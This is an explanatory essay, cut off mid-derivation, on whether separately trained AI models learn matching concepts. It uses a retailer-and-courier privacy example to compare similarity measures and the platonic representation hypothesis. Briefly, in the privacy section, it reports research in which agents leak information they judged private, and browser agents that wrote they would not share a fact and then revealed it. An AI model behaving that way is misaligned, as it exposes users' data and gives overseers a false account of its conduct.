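# Do separately trained AI models learn the same concepts, and can agents rely on it when they make agreements?

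## What it means for two AI agents to share a concept

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organisation and can exchange messages with other agents. When two agents make an agreement, its terms are mostly ordinary words. Different developers train the agents' models, using data and methods that only partly overlap, so it is an open question whether a word in the agreement refers to the same things for both agents. Several machine learning groups have found that separately trained models organise their inputs in similar ways. Philosophers have debated for much longer what gives a word or a mental state its content, and they still disagree.

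Suppose a retailer's agent and a courier's agent, built by different companies, exchange customer records to sort out failed deliveries. They agree that neither will disclose "sensitive" customer information to anyone else. Both treat card numbers as sensitive. But the records also contain an order for a pregnancy test, and a note asking the driver to leave a parcel next door because the customer is in hospital until Friday. The retailer's agent treats both as sensitive and discloses neither. The courier's agent treats only the order as sensitive, so it forwards the note to a subcontractor and still keeps the rule as it understands it.

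Software can check that a rule ran. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which a company's own infrastructure compares each outgoing message with written policies, such as who may receive it and whether it contains inventory levels or internal price limits. Such a check works on categories that someone has already defined, but even then a mechanical comparison of text can miss disclosures. If a rule permits an agent to name only a customer's country, "California" reveals part of "San Francisco" without repeating it. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, tested eleven language models on such rules and found that 62% of the violations were partial disclosures like this. They could count them because places form a hierarchy from city to continent, and because another language model worked out what indirect phrases referred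 to. "Sensitive" has no such hierarchy, and a model asked to judge it would apply the word in its own way.

People who design agent systems know this problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists it as "semantic divergence", where counterparties use the same vocabulary with different operational meanings. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) distinguishes delivering and formatting a message from agreeing on what it means. The closest published case to the retailer and the courier is in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026). One agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. The sender applies the term to any concern, but the receiver applies it only to severe ones, and nothing in the exchange reveals the difference until something goes wrong.

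### Networks, layers and representations

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes a new list to the next layer, so a network with *L* layers is a chain of *L* functions. Each number in a layer's output is the activation of one artificial neuron. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the final output closer to a target, which for a language model is usually the next piece of a text. Nobody specifies what each neuron between the input and the final output should compute.

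A *representation*, also commonly called an embedding, is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes internally for an input. Within one model, similar inputs tend to get similar vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives an example in which the vector for "dog" is relatively close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

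Comparing two models' vectors number by number makes no sense, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and the layers may not even be the same size. Take two imaginary models with two neurons each. The retailer's model represents a home address as (4, 1), the hospital note as (4, 2) and the colour of a jacket as (0, 1). The courier's model represents them as (1, 4), (2, 4) and (1, 0). The vectors differ at every position, but only because the neurons are numbered in the opposite order. The distances between them are the same in both models, with the address 1 away from the note and 4 away from the jacket colour.

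Reordering the neurons is the simplest way to change a network's internal representation without changing its outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, where an input *x* gives the representation *W*₁*x* in the middle layer and the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves every output the same, but the numbers in the middle layer may change beyond recognition. Researchers therefore compare how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, using similarity scores that ignore at least the order of the neurons and usually rotations as well.

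### Four things that "sharing a concept" can mean

Here, a *concept* is whatever in a model sorts cases under a term and guides what the model does with them. Its *extension* is the set of cases it applies to. The hospital note is in the extension of the retailer's "sensitive" but not the courier's. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, Schoenegger and colleagues make this testable by showing an agent observable cases and recording whether it assents to the term, dissents or stays neutral on each. They take that pattern of responses as the term's meaning for that agent. An extension measured this way depends on the cases tried, so two agents may agree on every record they have been shown and disagree on the next.

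With these terms in place, the claim that two agents share the concept "sensitive" could mean any of the following.

Two models have a *similar arrangement* when they place roughly the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, as in the imaginary models above. Most published evidence on convergence concerns this property.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a die whose rolls it sees. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, so that knowing the second is enough to work out the first. (In the approximate version, knowing the second leaves little uncertainty about the first.) The question arises even for agents that make the same predictions, since they can do so with different internal variables. Translating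 one variable into another may also work in only one direction. For example, a sensitivity grade from 1 to 5 tells you whether the grade exceeds 3, but you can't recover the grade from that answer alone.

*The same verdicts.* Both agents put the same cases under the term.

*The same role in decisions.* Both agents act on the verdict in the same way, by leaving anything they judge "sensitive" out of the messages they send.

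Two models can arrange inputs similarly even when a concept in one can't be translated into the other, because a similarity score summarises many inputs at once. Customer records, for example, differ mostly in product, price and region. If both models arrange the records by those features, they will score as highly similar even if only the retailer's model also has a variable for how much a leak would hurt the customer. Complete similarity would rule this out. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity so strictly that each representation must preserve everything about the input, which guarantees that both retain what any deterministic task requires. Real models fall well short of that standard. According to Quanta Magazine, early comparisons found that models' representations were often similar but far from identical.

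Two models can also arrange their representations similarly and still give different verdicts. This can be proved with the network of Braun and colleagues, where changing *W*₂ but not *W*₁ changes the outputs and leaves the representations exactly the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), makes a related point. If someone applied a score that ignores the order of the neurons to final outputs, it would treat two models as equivalent when one is certain of "sensitive" and the other certain of "not sensitive".

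Trained language models show the same separation. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models and scored the similarity of their middle layers, with 1 being a perfect match. Pairs of models scored 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different ones. Hard problems probably raise both similarity and disagreement, so we can't conclude that similarity causes disagreement. But models with a similarity score of 0.95 can evidently still give different answers.

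Even if one agent's variable can be translated into the other's, the two agents may still reach different verdicts. Suppose both agents in the running example grade each record from 1 to 5 and their grades always match. If the retailer's agent withholds records graded 3 or higher and the courier's agent withholds those graded 4 or higher, they disagree about every record graded 3. Such records may be common. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025), 13 language models rated the privacy of 250 texts, including emails, medical questions and shop reviews, on a similar scale, and the ratings clustered around 3, "somewhat private".

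Their study also gives a fair indication of how far judgments of what is sensitive agree in practice. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 13 models reached 0.58. The seven closed models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reached 0.84, and OpenAI's three models reached 0.98. (Newer models have since replaced all of these.) The 677 human raters reached 0.39. So the courier and the retailer might seldom disagree if they had both bought from the same supplier, and in any case two large models may well agree better than two employees would. The remaining differences can be quite specific. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models, notably variants of OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5, counted any note or laptop as sensitive whatever was on it. Models also disagree with one another most on texts that divide people, as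 *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports, and those cases are the most likely to end in a dispute.

Giving models the same instructions helps them agree, but they still disagree in some cases. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google classified passages of privacy policies using the same prompt, which a privacy professional had refined over about 280 disputed classifications. All three models gave the same label in 78.3% of cases.

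Finally, two agents can make the same judgments and act on them differently. Both may say that the hospital note is sensitive, yet the courier's agent may still include it when briefing a subcontractor. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for this gap between judgment and action in four models of about seven or eight billion weights each. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's representations, and it distinguished appropriate from inappropriate information sharing almost perfectly. Yet one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave away private information in 42.5% of 200 role-played situations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's representations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses that this does not show the model uses the information, which has to be tested by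 intervening on the model.

The models in that experiment were small, but the gap also appears in what models write and do. *Privacy in Action* (2025) describes earlier benchmarks in which models correctly label information as private, then leak it when they write freely. When browser agents in *AgentTell* (2026) wrote that they would not share a fact, they still revealed it in more than half of those sessions, for instance by opening the help page for the subscription plan they were supposed to keep secret.

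Two agents can reach the same verdicts and act alike without arranging their concepts similarly inside. Braun and colleagues built a network that solves its task correctly while its middle layer lays out the inputs in the shape of an elephant. Networks that must keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed have less of this freedom, because their representations have to reflect the task. This is some reason to expect models that do the same job to have similar representations. An agreement, however, depends on the agents' verdicts and conduct, so Schoenegger and colleagues don't require identical representations. They certify a term only if two agents rarely contradict each other on a sample of cases. They tried this on two versions of one small model, which they had deliberately trained to apply six content-moderation terms differently. Only two terms passed, one of which was "sensitive",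 with 2% contradictions. Both versions came from the same original model, so the result is weak evidence about agents from different companies.

### From similar representations to a binding term

The reasoning that would let the retailer and the courier skip such a test runs as follows:

1. The representations of separately trained models are similar.
2. Therefore their concepts match.
3. Therefore a term to which two agents agree binds both to the same thing.

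Wentworth and Lorell come close to moving from 1 to 2 when they cite the similarity of modern networks as evidence that internal concepts converge, though they add that the mathematics to guarantee this has been missing. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) mentions the wider hope that convergence would make advanced systems easier to compare, combine or align.

The difficulty is that "match" can mean two things. If it means similar arrangement, statement 2 only repeats statement 1, and statement 3 does not follow. If it means the same verdicts and the same role in decisions, statement 3 becomes plausible, but similarity scores alone are not enough evidence for statement 2. This objection does not rule out the more modest claim that similar representations might make matching verdicts more likely without guaranteeing them. How much more likely, and for which terms,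 is an empirical question.

Researchers interpret this similarity in three ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the environment determines certain variables, which they call natural latents, that any agent can recover if it models the environment adequately. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) reply to Huh, Cheung and colleagues that similar structure is not enough to determine what an internal state represents, because that also depends on how the system uses the state.

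## How similarity between two models' representations is measured

To compare two models, a researcher runs the same *n* inputs through both and stores the resulting vectors in two tables. Table *X* has a row for each input and a column for each neuron in the chosen layer of the first model, and table *Y* has the same layout for the second. Row 5 belongs to the same input in both tables, but the columns do not correspond.

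A similarity measure turns the two tables into a single number. Klabunde and colleagues' survey defines more than thirty such measures. They differ in what they compare and in which changes to a table leave the score unchanged. The mildest change is reordering the columns. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or evenly enlarging the cloud of points can change every number in the table but not the cloud's shape. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the cloud, which changes the relative distances between points.

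### Five common measures

The formulas below apply after the researcher has subtracted each column's average from its entries, which removes any overall shift. ‖*M*‖ is the size of a table *M*, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Two models score high if pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other. Rotating, reflecting or enlarging a model's representation, or reordering its neurons, doesn't change the score. Because the covariances are squared, the few directions in which the inputs vary most dominate the score. For the customer records in the first section, those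 directions would be product, price and region.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The researcher lists the distances between all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of inputs in each model, and correlates the ranks in the two lists:

RSA = corr(rank(distances in *X*), rank(distances in *Y*)).

A score of 1 means that both models put the pairs in the same order, from closest to farthest apart. The kind of distance used determines which changes to a model's representations affect the score. With straight-line distance, the score stays the same under rotation, enlargement and any distortion that keeps the distances in order. The neuroscientists who introduced RSA instead used one minus the correlation between two vectors, and with that measure a rotation can change the score.

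Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of *X*'s columns and a weighted sum of *Y*'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(*Xu*, *Yv*), over all weights *u* and *v*.

CCA then finds the next best pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations, which any invertible linear map leaves unchanged. CCA therefore treats more representations as equivalent than any other measure here that compares numerical values. The argument for ignoring such maps is that the network's next layer could undo them. Klabunde and colleagues recount an objection from the developers of CKA that once a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, all representations of full rank become equivalent, so two unrelated models would get a perfect score. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in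 which the inputs hardly vary, so stretching a representation can change the score.

The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection *Q* of one table onto the other:

*d* = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖.

A distance of zero means the two clouds have the same shape and size. Enlarging one cloud changes the distance, unless the researcher first scales both tables to the same size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) convert the distance *d* to a similarity, 1 − *d*/‖*Y*‖, which is 1 for a perfect fit and can be negative for a poor one.

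Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the *k* inputs closest to each input. If *N*ₓ(*i*) and *N*ᵧ(*i*) are the sets of neighbours of input *i* in the two models, then

overlap = average over all *i* of |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*.

The score stays the same as long as each input's nearest neighbours do, however much the distances change. Huh and colleagues used this measure, with *k* = 10, for their main evidence of convergence. Jaccard similarity is a closely related measure that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs in at least one of the two sets, instead of by *k*. Two models that share half of every neighbourhood score 0.5 on overlap and 0.33 on Jaccard.

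### Three pairs of terms on a line

Suppose two models each place six terms on a line. Pair P is "card number" and "bank account", pair Q is "pregnancy test" and "hospital stay", and pair R is "jacket colour" and "shoe size". Model A puts P at 0 and 1, Q at 10 and 11, and R at 30 and 31. Model B puts P in the same place but swaps the other two pairs, with R at 10 and 11 and Q at 30 and 31.

| Measure | Score | What a reader would conclude |
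|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 1.00 | The models match perfectly |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | 0.50 | They agree about half of each neighbourhood |
| CCA | 0.14 | They are weakly related |
| RSA | 0.04 | They are unrelated |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | They are unrelated |
| Procrustes similarity | −0.31 | Even the best alignment leaves an error larger than model B's whole representation |

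The overlap at *k* = 1 is perfect because every term's nearest neighbour is its partner in both models. RSA uses all 15 distances. The three distances within pairs are the shortest in both models, which raises the correlation. But the four distances between payment and health terms are about 10 in model A and about 30 in model B, and the four between payment and clothing terms change the other way. The differences in these eight distances almost exactly cancel the increase from the three short ones. The remaining four distances, between health and clothing terms, are about 20 in both models and have very little effect on the correlation. CKA and CCA differ here only because, with a single column, CKA is the square of CCA.

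Each of these scores is correct for what it measures. The overlap at *k* = 1 correctly shows whether both models treat a pregnancy test and a hospital stay as similar. But suppose each agent applies "sensitive" to everything within 20 of "card number". The agent with model A then protects health details and discloses shoe sizes, and the agent with model B does the reverse. Someone who had seen only the perfect score would have wrongly expected the two agents to protect the same information.

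*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains such splits by ordering measures according to the relation they compare. Two models that agree exactly on all distances must also agree on the order of those distances, and two that agree on the order must have the same neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the six terms show. With *k* fixed at 10, a larger test set also compares the models on finer distinctions, because the ten nearest of 100,000 records are usually much closer to a given record than the ten nearest of 1,000.

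A measure that ignores distances can also be global. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) build a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and count the links that both trees contain. The trees for models A and B share three of their five links, the ones within the pairs, so the score is 0.6. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, so part of this global score repeats the local one.

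### Joining two networks

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's representations. The researcher takes the first layers of one trained network and the later layers of another, freezes both, and trains a small joining layer between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the result as a penalty:

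stitching penalty = error of the joined network − error of the network that supplied the later layers.

A penalty near zero means that the second network's later layers work about as well with the first network's representations as with their own.

The joining layer has to be simple, usually a linear map, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues also joined an untrained network with random weights to a trained one. The penalty was high, so the joining layer wasn't learning the task by itself. When they instead retrained all the later layers, they could no longer use the result to tell a trained network from a random one.

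The penalty has some advantages over a similarity score. If someone adds a thousand columns of random numbers to a representation, CKA falls, but a joining layer can discard them. The penalty can also differ by direction, since network 1's representations may work in network 2 even if network 2's don't work in network 1. And it is measured in units people understand, such as percentage points of accuracy. When Bansal and colleagues joined image classifiers trained with labels to others trained without them, the error rose by at most 5 percentage points. CKA for such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the architecture and the task.

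The result, however, depends on the task, so the same two models can be fully compatible for one task and not for another. In the six-term example, the joining layer can only multiply model A's positions by a constant and shift them. If model B's later layers pick out payment terms by checking for positions below 5, model A's positions work without any adjustment and the penalty is zero. If they pick out health terms by checking for positions above 20, no such joining layer can succeed, because the health terms are in the middle in model A and scaling and shifting can't move them to the end. At best, four of the six terms are classified correctly.

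Stitching can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined layers from very different depths of small image networks and still got high accuracy, as long as the layer taken from the first network was deeper than the point where it entered the second. They suspect that the joining layer had learned to produce some other input that happened to give the right outputs, rather than the representation that the second network normally uses. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that training the joining layer on final outputs can be too forgiving, while training it to reproduce the second network's activations can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that the later layers ignore. It is also disputed whether success without these problems would show shared meaning.

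### Why unrelated models score above zero

On several measures, even two unrelated representations score above zero, and how far above depends on the size of the models.

CKA tends to score unrelated models above zero because it squares covariances. If two models are unrelated, the covariance between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other is zero on average, but in a finite sample it comes out slightly positive or negative, and its square is always positive. Gröger and colleagues show that for standardised random data each squared covariance averages 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs. With *d* neurons in each model there are *d*² of them, so the numerator of CKA averages *d*²/(*n* − 1). After division by the denominator, the baseline grows roughly as *d*/*n*, and for pure noise it is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 128 neurons would score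 about 0.11, and two of 4,096 neurons about 0.8. Real representations vary in fewer independent directions than noise does, so their baseline is lower, but a wider model can still look more similar to others merely because it is wider.

Neighbour overlap has a much smaller baseline. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one model has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the other, where *n* is the number of inputs, whatever the width. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%. The baseline can be large when there are very few inputs. In the six-term example it is 0.2 at *k* = 1 and 0.4 at *k* = 2, so the table's score of 0.5 at *k* = 2 is hardly better than chance. At *k* = 3 the baseline is 0.6 and the overlap is 0.33, so two models with a perfect score at *k* = 1 are well below chance at *k* = 3.

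Researchers add a further distortion when they choose which layers to compare. They don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often score every combination and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 combinations. Even if none of the layers are related, the highest score will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues prove that this excess grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of combinations. This growth is slow, but it still favours deeper models, which also tend to be wider.

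### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high each pair of models would score if nothing connected them. The procedure works with any of the measures above:

1. Compute the score *s* for the two tables as they are.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that one model's vector for the hospital note might now be paired with the other's vector for a jacket colour. Each table keeps its width and its own internal shape, but the correspondence between them is gone. Compute the score again, and repeat this with, say, 200 different shuffles.
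3. Put the 200 shuffled scores and the real one in order, and take the value 95% of the way up (the 191st of 201) as the threshold τ. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the real score, where *s*ₘₐₓ is the highest value that the measure can take, usually 1:

calibrated score = max( (*s* − τ) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − τ), 0 ).

Scores at or below the threshold become 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. This correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose two wide models score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two narrow models score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05. After calibration, the wide pair scores 0.20 and the narrow pair scores 0.26.

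A researcher who reports the best score from many layer combinations has to repeat the same search after each shuffle. The researcher applies each shuffle to all the layers of one model at once and adds the highest resulting score to the ordered list. Calibrating each combination separately and then taking the best is not enough, because when Gröger and colleagues tried this on random data, the result still rose with the number of layers.

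Calibration discounts the perfect match on the six terms entirely. Shuffling reproduces all three pairs by chance one time in 15, which is more than 5%, so the threshold is 1, the highest possible score, and no result could exceed it. With a fourth pair, the chance would fall to one in 105.

A calibrated score above zero shows only that the two models are related in some way, which is a weak finding. If half of the test inputs are in English and half in French, two models that separate the languages and agree on nothing else will still score higher than the shuffled comparisons. The shuffle also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so records that come in groups, such as several from the same customer, need a more restricted shuffle that keeps the groups intact. In published results, calibration removed most of the growth of CKA with model size but not that of neighbour overlap, though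 Shi and colleagues trace at least part of the lost CKA growth to the step that calibrates a maximum over layers.

### How far the measures agree

Different measures must agree in some cases. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two representations with a linear CKA close to 1 are also close under Procrustes, if both are scaled to fit. It also explains why RSA and CKA usually rise and fall together, although they can still rank models differently.

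Coarse comparisons, such as those between trained models and untrained controls, are also fairly safe. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked 27 representations similarly, but much of that agreement came from the gap between trained models and controls, which included sound features that no model had learned. Without the controls, the three measures disagreed substantially about the trained models. This disagreement matters for two commercial agents because both would run on trained models.

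*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic test of these measures, comparing 24 of them on models of text, images and graphs. There is no general right answer for how similar two representations are, so the researchers built six situations that each have a defensible answer. In two of them, models that behave more differently should get lower similarity scores. In the other four, the researchers controlled how the models differed. For example, they trained some models on data with a planted shortcut that revealed the correct label, and others on data where the shortcut was useless, then checked whether a measure's scores distinguished the two groups.

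No measure did well on all the tests. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. How the data was prepared also made a large difference. One test was to separate language models trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or wholly random labels. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether the tables are first scaled to the same size scored 0.49 and 0.86 out of 1 on it.

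Their results for BERT, an older language model, are the most direct evidence on whether similar representations predict similar verdicts. The researchers trained ten copies to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, varying only the random seed. The correlation between a pair's CKA score and how closely its outputs matched was 0.48, and the best of the 24 measures reached 0.56. Similarity therefore predicted agreement to some extent, but left much of the variation unexplained, even for near-identical models on a simple task. In the shortcut test with BERT, CKA scored 0.38 and the best measures 0.64, where 1 would be perfect separation, but on the image model CKA separated the groups perfectly. Two language models may therefore have a high CKA score even though they rely on different features of the text.

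None of these measures has an agreed value at which two representations count as "the same". Bansal and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what separates a CKA of 0.9 from one of 0.8. Cosine similarity, which many measures use to compare individual vectors, is also hard to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that a value of 0.95 sounds nearly perfect but still means an angle of 18 degrees. Gröger and colleagues say that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, so they report only whether there is evidence of convergence beyond chance. In the scheme of Shi and colleagues, every test of whether two models match includes a tolerance that the researcher has to choose. A stitching penalty does have a unit, but an extra 3% of errors could be trivial for the retailer and the courier if the errors affect jacket colours, and serious if they affect hospital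 notes.

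## The view that models converge on one description of reality

Two models trained on different data may still resemble each other because all their data came from the same world. In a 2024 position paper, Huh and colleagues generalize this idea into the platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

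Huh and colleagues picture the world as a series of events, *Z*. Cameras record these events as images, *X*, and people describe them in text, *Y*. A vision model receives only images and a language model only text, but both kinds of data come from the same events. The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. They use "a statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over events, which describes which events happen and how likely they are to happen together.

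The hypothesis therefore claims both that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, and that these representations approach a model of the world's events. The second claim is harder to establish. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

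### Earlier findings

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, but the worst-matched ones reached correlations of only about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each had also learned some rare ones of its own, even though all four were almost equally accurate, at about 58.7%.

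Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the early layers of a network trained to recognise scenes to the later layers of one trained to recognise objects. The object network alone misclassified 43% of images. Replacing its first layer with the scene network's left the error at 43%, but replacing the first five raised it to 65%. When the five replacement layers came from another object network, the error was 50%. Huh and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that different datasets lead to similar representations, which is true of the early layers but much less so of the later ones.

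Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own kind of internal representation. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks are alike, as happy families are in the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. Their stitching experiments supported the Anna Karenina scenario. In one, they replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, and the joined network did better than the original. The extra data had apparently produced a better version of the same features. Huh and colleagues accept the Anna Karenina scenario and add that successful networks share a model of reality.

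They also cite work that connected models across languages and types of data. In one study, researchers connected a network trained on English to one trained on French without training a joining layer. In another, researchers needed only a single linear map to feed a vision model's representations into a language model, which could then answer questions about pictures.

### Two experiments

To test whether more capable models are more alike, Huh and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs from the Places-365 dataset through 78 vision models and measured neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. They also tested each model on 19 other image classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. Models that solved many tasks had representations more similar to one another than models that solved few.

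Besides capability, the models differed in design and training data. Seventeen were vision transformers, a newer and often larger design. The other 61 used an older design, and 56 of those were trained on research datasets that included many synthetic images. Training on synthetic images may give a model unusual representations regardless of its capability.

Comparing vision models with language models is a harder test. As Quanta Magazine explains, models that learn from the same data could become more alike by picking up the same quirks of that data, which is less likely if one learns from images and the other from text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. They checked whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The language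 models, 11 of them according to Quanta Magazine, came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the best score.

The overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted web text. It was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, and fell when CLIP was retrained to classify images. Language models that were more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This fits the idea that the shared structure is useful knowledge about the world, although larger models could simply score higher on everything.

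Even so, the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give a score of just over 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

The result also depends on the measure. When they first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also counts distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. But such distances can matter, as they did for the six terms in the previous section, and Shi and colleagues point out that models would have to agree on all of them to converge fully. Re-tests, including those by Gröger and colleagues and in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), found that the trend depends heavily on the measure and the test data.

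### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models would converge.

Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. A model that only sorts parcels by weight can represent the customer's hospital note in almost any way. If it must also translate the note, answer medical questions and predict the customer's reply, far fewer representations will work. Predicting the next word in all kinds of text amounts to doing a very large number of such tasks.

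Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a version of this. In their setting, a system receives noisy observations of a hidden point with *D* coordinates. For each of several tasks, it has to give the probability that the point lies on one side of a straight boundary. If the boundaries face in at least *D* independent directions, any system that gives the correct probabilities must encode the best available estimate of the point. Each probability determines how far the estimate lies from one boundary, and enough of these distances fix its position. The proof needs noise, since without it the probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and would not depend on distance. It also covers only the coordinates on which the tasks depend. If none of the courier's training tasks depend on how much a leak would hurt a customer, its model need not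 represent that harm.

*Capacity.* Suppose there is one best representation for the usual training objectives. Small networks can't compute it, so two of them may learn different approximations. Large networks are more likely to learn it, even if their designs differ.

Huh and colleagues argue that networks favour simple solutions, and that this bias grows with size. The bias would counter the fact that a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would make two networks less alike. Part of the bias may come from weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and part from the training process itself.

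A later theorem gives a different cause. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a result that *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) introduced for deep linear networks. As with the two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues, many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, and almost none of them give two networks matching representations. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, takes steps of finite size on small random batches of data. This has nearly the same effect as minimising

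average of ℓ + η · average of ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the error on one example, η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient, which shows how the error changes with the weights. Among equally accurate solutions, training therefore favours those with small gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that this leads two networks of different depth and width to representations that match perfectly up to rotation and scale, even if each receives a differently transformed version of the same inputs.

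None of the three pressures explains this match, because all the competing solutions compute the same function and so are equally capable and equally simple. Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues list as a possible source of convergence, prevents a perfect match in this model. So does giving one network relevant information that the other lacks, or training the networks on differently transformed targets. Real language models are not linear, so the theorem doesn't show what happens in them. But it does make similarity between two models weaker evidence that both found the simplest description of the world.

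### A world in which convergence follows

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which models trained on images and on text must learn the same structure. The argument goes as follows:

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each event produces exactly one image and one text, and no two events produce the same image or the same text.
2. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that two observations from nearby times are *a* and *b*, and let *P*(*a*) be how often *a* occurs overall.
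3. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell whether they come from nearby times or were drawn independently. Nearby pairs occur with probability *P*(*a*, *b*) and independent ones with probability *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*). By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of the log odds is log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + *c*. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*, and *c* depends only on the share of nearby pairs in training.
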